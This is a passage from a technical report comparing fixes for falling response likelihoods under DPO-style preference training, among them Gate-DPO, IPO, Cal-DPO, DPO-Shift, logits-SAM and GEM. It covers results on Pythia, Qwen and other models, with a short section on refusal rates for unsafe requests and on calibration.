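
### A comparison on one small model

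Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic-HH with each of these methods except MaPPO. They also tested Ren and Sutherland's proposed remedy, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. The table gives the average changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training. The unrelated responses include answers to other questions, random sentences and shuffled words.

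| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
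| IPO with sequence-level gate | 7.43 | +0.96 | −1.46 |
| Cal-DPO with sequence-level gate | 7.15 | +1.51 | −1.04 |

A change of −11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, and a change of +1.17 makes it about three times as likely. IPO and sequence-level Gate-DPO reached the same gap, but Gate-DPO did better on both chosen and unrelated responses.

The comparison with DPO is less fair, because DPO's gap is much larger. The table doesn't include DPO with fewer epochs or a larger β, either of which might have limited the gap to about 8.5 and done less damage. Also, a fall in the likelihood of unrelated responses is a sign of squeezing but isn't itself harmful, since a good model should assign shuffled words a low probability.

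Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The reported changes in chosen and rejected responses for SFT followed by DPO imply a gap of 11.06, not 8.86. In a separate test with supposedly the same amount of training, DPO lowered chosen responses by 4.84 instead of 11.90. IPO's gap of 8.48 is well above its target of 5. The direction of the large differences is probably more reliable than their size.

DPO-Shift barely helped here, although it made a great difference to Llama 3 8B. Mouiche and Bahi do not state which f they used. If f was close to 1, the contrast may be due to how far log-probabilities fell in each case. Here the log-probability of rejected responses fell by about 25, so an f of 0.95 would change the gap in the loss by only about 1.3. Log-probabilities probably fell much further in Llama, since the difference between perplexities of 4.5 and 19.0 amounts to about 290 in log-probability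 over a 200-token response.

### Does supervised training on rejected responses help?

Ren and Sutherland found that adding rejected responses to the SFT data slowed the decline in probability under DPO. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, however, the probability of the chosen responses fell slightly further with this method than with DPO alone.

The model and data are unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both teams trained Pythia models on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The choice of measure explains part of it, because the extra SFT did help on other measures in the newer comparison. Unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, and rejected responses fell less in all four models tested.

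The extra SFT may also have two opposing effects. It makes rejected responses more likely, which should reduce squeezing, but Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT made the probability of other responses fall faster under DPO. The net effect could depend on how long the SFT lasted.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, also found that the starting model matters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to prefer correct answers to "11 × 12 = ?" over wrong ones. The correct answers became more likely, but so did the answer the model had favored from the start, which was in neither group. Their remedy combines SFT and preference training in one procedure and adds a penalty whenever the rejected response's gradient is larger than the chosen one's. In that case, gradient entanglement tends to make both responses less likely.

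### Measuring the gradient somewhere else

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces logits-SAM, which keeps the DPO loss but computes its gradient at slightly different weights. The method moves the output layer a small distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the original weights.

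In the sky example, when training pushes "loud" down, the temporary move makes "loud" more likely and "blue" less likely. The gradient measured after this move raises "blue" by less. If the temporary move has length 1 in the logits, a step of size 1 takes "blue" from 0.600 to 0.658 instead of 0.683, while "loud" still falls to about 0.002.

Real training uses a much smaller move. The best ρ in the tests was 0.0001. The logits at any position can move by at most ρ times the length of the hidden vector, which is 0.01 if that length is 100. This makes it unclear how much of the measured benefit comes from less squeezing.

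The benefit is fairly consistent. In Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM raised the probability of chosen responses compared with ordinary DPO and stopped the most likely responses from becoming more likely. In Mistral-7B, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 19.0 to 23.1 percent. Training took only 2 to 3 percent longer.

### Keeping alternatives alive during SFT

In Tülu 3, the largest drop in entropy came during SFT, before any preference training, and a better preference loss can't prevent that. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss called GEM. Cross-entropy lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to its probability, whereas GEM sharpens the probabilities first, with a temperature of 0.7 in the main experiments. In the four-token example from the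 start of this report, with "No" as the correct token, a step of size 1 changes the logits as follows:

| Loss | Yes | No | Maybe | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.644 | +0.763 | −0.087 | −0.032 |
| GEM | −0.763 | +0.817 | −0.044 | −0.010 |

GEM takes more probability from the model's wrong favorite token and much less from unlikely tokens. Its optimal distribution is also flatter than the data's. If a text continues one way 80 percent of the time and another way 20 percent, the optimal probabilities under GEM are 73 and 27 percent. This would harm the calibration of a model that otherwise matched the data, but it might offset overconfidence from other causes.

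After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. With 100 attempts per programming problem, the GEM model solved 82.5 percent and the cross-entropy model 75.5 percent, although they did equally well with a single attempt. GEM also reduced the average drop in score on six general benchmarks from 1.5 points to 0.3. Adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy worked badly, because it raised the probability of nonsensical tokens and put stray fragments into the text.

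### Results on larger models

Gate-DPO's results include two 7-billion-parameter models, but both are old, and DPO caused little of the side effect in one of them. On Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it raised them in LLaMA-7B. With Gate-DPO, chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

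The methods ranked similarly in Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-410M. In the Qwen model, rejected responses fell by 10.45 under DPO, 9.20 under DPO-Shift, 2.16 under IPO, 1.58 under sequence-level Gate-DPO and 1.07 under Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues also found that, in a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, chosen responses rose above their reference probability under Cal-DPO and fell below it under DPO. The figures for unrelated responses cover only Pythia-410M.

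The evidence that Gate-DPO gives better answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, picked the gated models' responses in 52 to 69 percent of comparisons, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. The judges chose the response closer in meaning to a reference answer and sometimes picked text that had broken down into repetition.

### Refusal and calibration

Luo and colleagues tested logits-SAM on the refusal problem that Razin and colleagues found, using the same Gemma-2B-IT model and the same unsafe requests. They also combined it with CHES filtering, which removes pairs of overly similar responses.

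| Training | Refusal rate, training prompts | Refusal rate, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

DPO did much less damage here than in the original experiment, where the refusal rate on training prompts fell to 54.8 percent. The high learning rate in that experiment may explain the difference. The held-out rates correspond to 47, 46, 49, 51 and 57 refusals out of 65 prompts, so logits-SAM alone gained only three refusals over DPO. The result for the combination is more convincing, but the table doesn't show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

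Log-probabilities can be a misleading measure of safety. IPO prevented most of the fall in the log-probabilities of chosen responses in Pythia-410M, yet Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates dropped under IPO as well as under DPO. In their Gate-DPO experiments, Mouiche and Bahi looked at log-probabilities and a small number of preferred answers, and they leave safety to future work. Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on general quality as well as log-probabilities.

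There is even less evidence on calibration. The results described here for Gate-DPO, DPO-Shift, logits-SAM and GEM are log-probabilities, entropies, refusal rates and quality scores, which don't measure calibration. The best evidence that a softmax model can recover its calibration still comes from calibration-aware fine-tuning. Limiting DPO's gap reduced confident errors in Mistral 7B, so a fixed target for that gap, like IPO's, might also help.

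### What do the remedies imply about the cause?

In Pythia-410M, sequence-level Gate-DPO prevented 95 percent of the fall in the likelihood of unrelated responses, and the likelihood of chosen responses rose instead of falling. It did this without changing the softmax, so the softmax can't be enough to cause the damage. At most, the softmax allows a poorly designed loss to cause it.

Someone who blames the softmax could reply that Gate-DPO works by holding back the updates that the softmax turns into squeezing. If training never pushes "loud" down, "blue" gains nothing, whatever the normalization. If squeezing needs both the updates and the softmax, we can't infer from Gate-DPO's success whether removing the softmax would also have worked. The theory behind logits-SAM supports this reply, because its correction depends on the curvature that the softmax gives the loss.

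The reply is right about squeezing, but the remedies don't show that squeezing caused most of the damage. IPO and Cal-DPO don't adjust for how unlikely a rejected response is, yet they prevented 72 and 89 percent of the fall in unrelated responses. This fits a simpler explanation, that DPO does harm by pushing too far.

Gradient entanglement could also explain why Gate-DPO helps chosen responses. In the earlier example, with a dot product of 5 and squared lengths of 4 and 9, DPO changed the chosen response by −1 and the rejected one by −4. With a gate of 0.5, the chosen response changes by 4 − 2.5 = +1.5 and the rejected one by 5 − 4.5 = +0.5. This calculation doesn't depend on the softmax. It also shows that gating risks making the rejected response more likely. Mouiche and Bahi observed this in LLaMA-7B, where token-level gating turned a fall of 0.88 in the rejected responses into a rise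 of 0.08.
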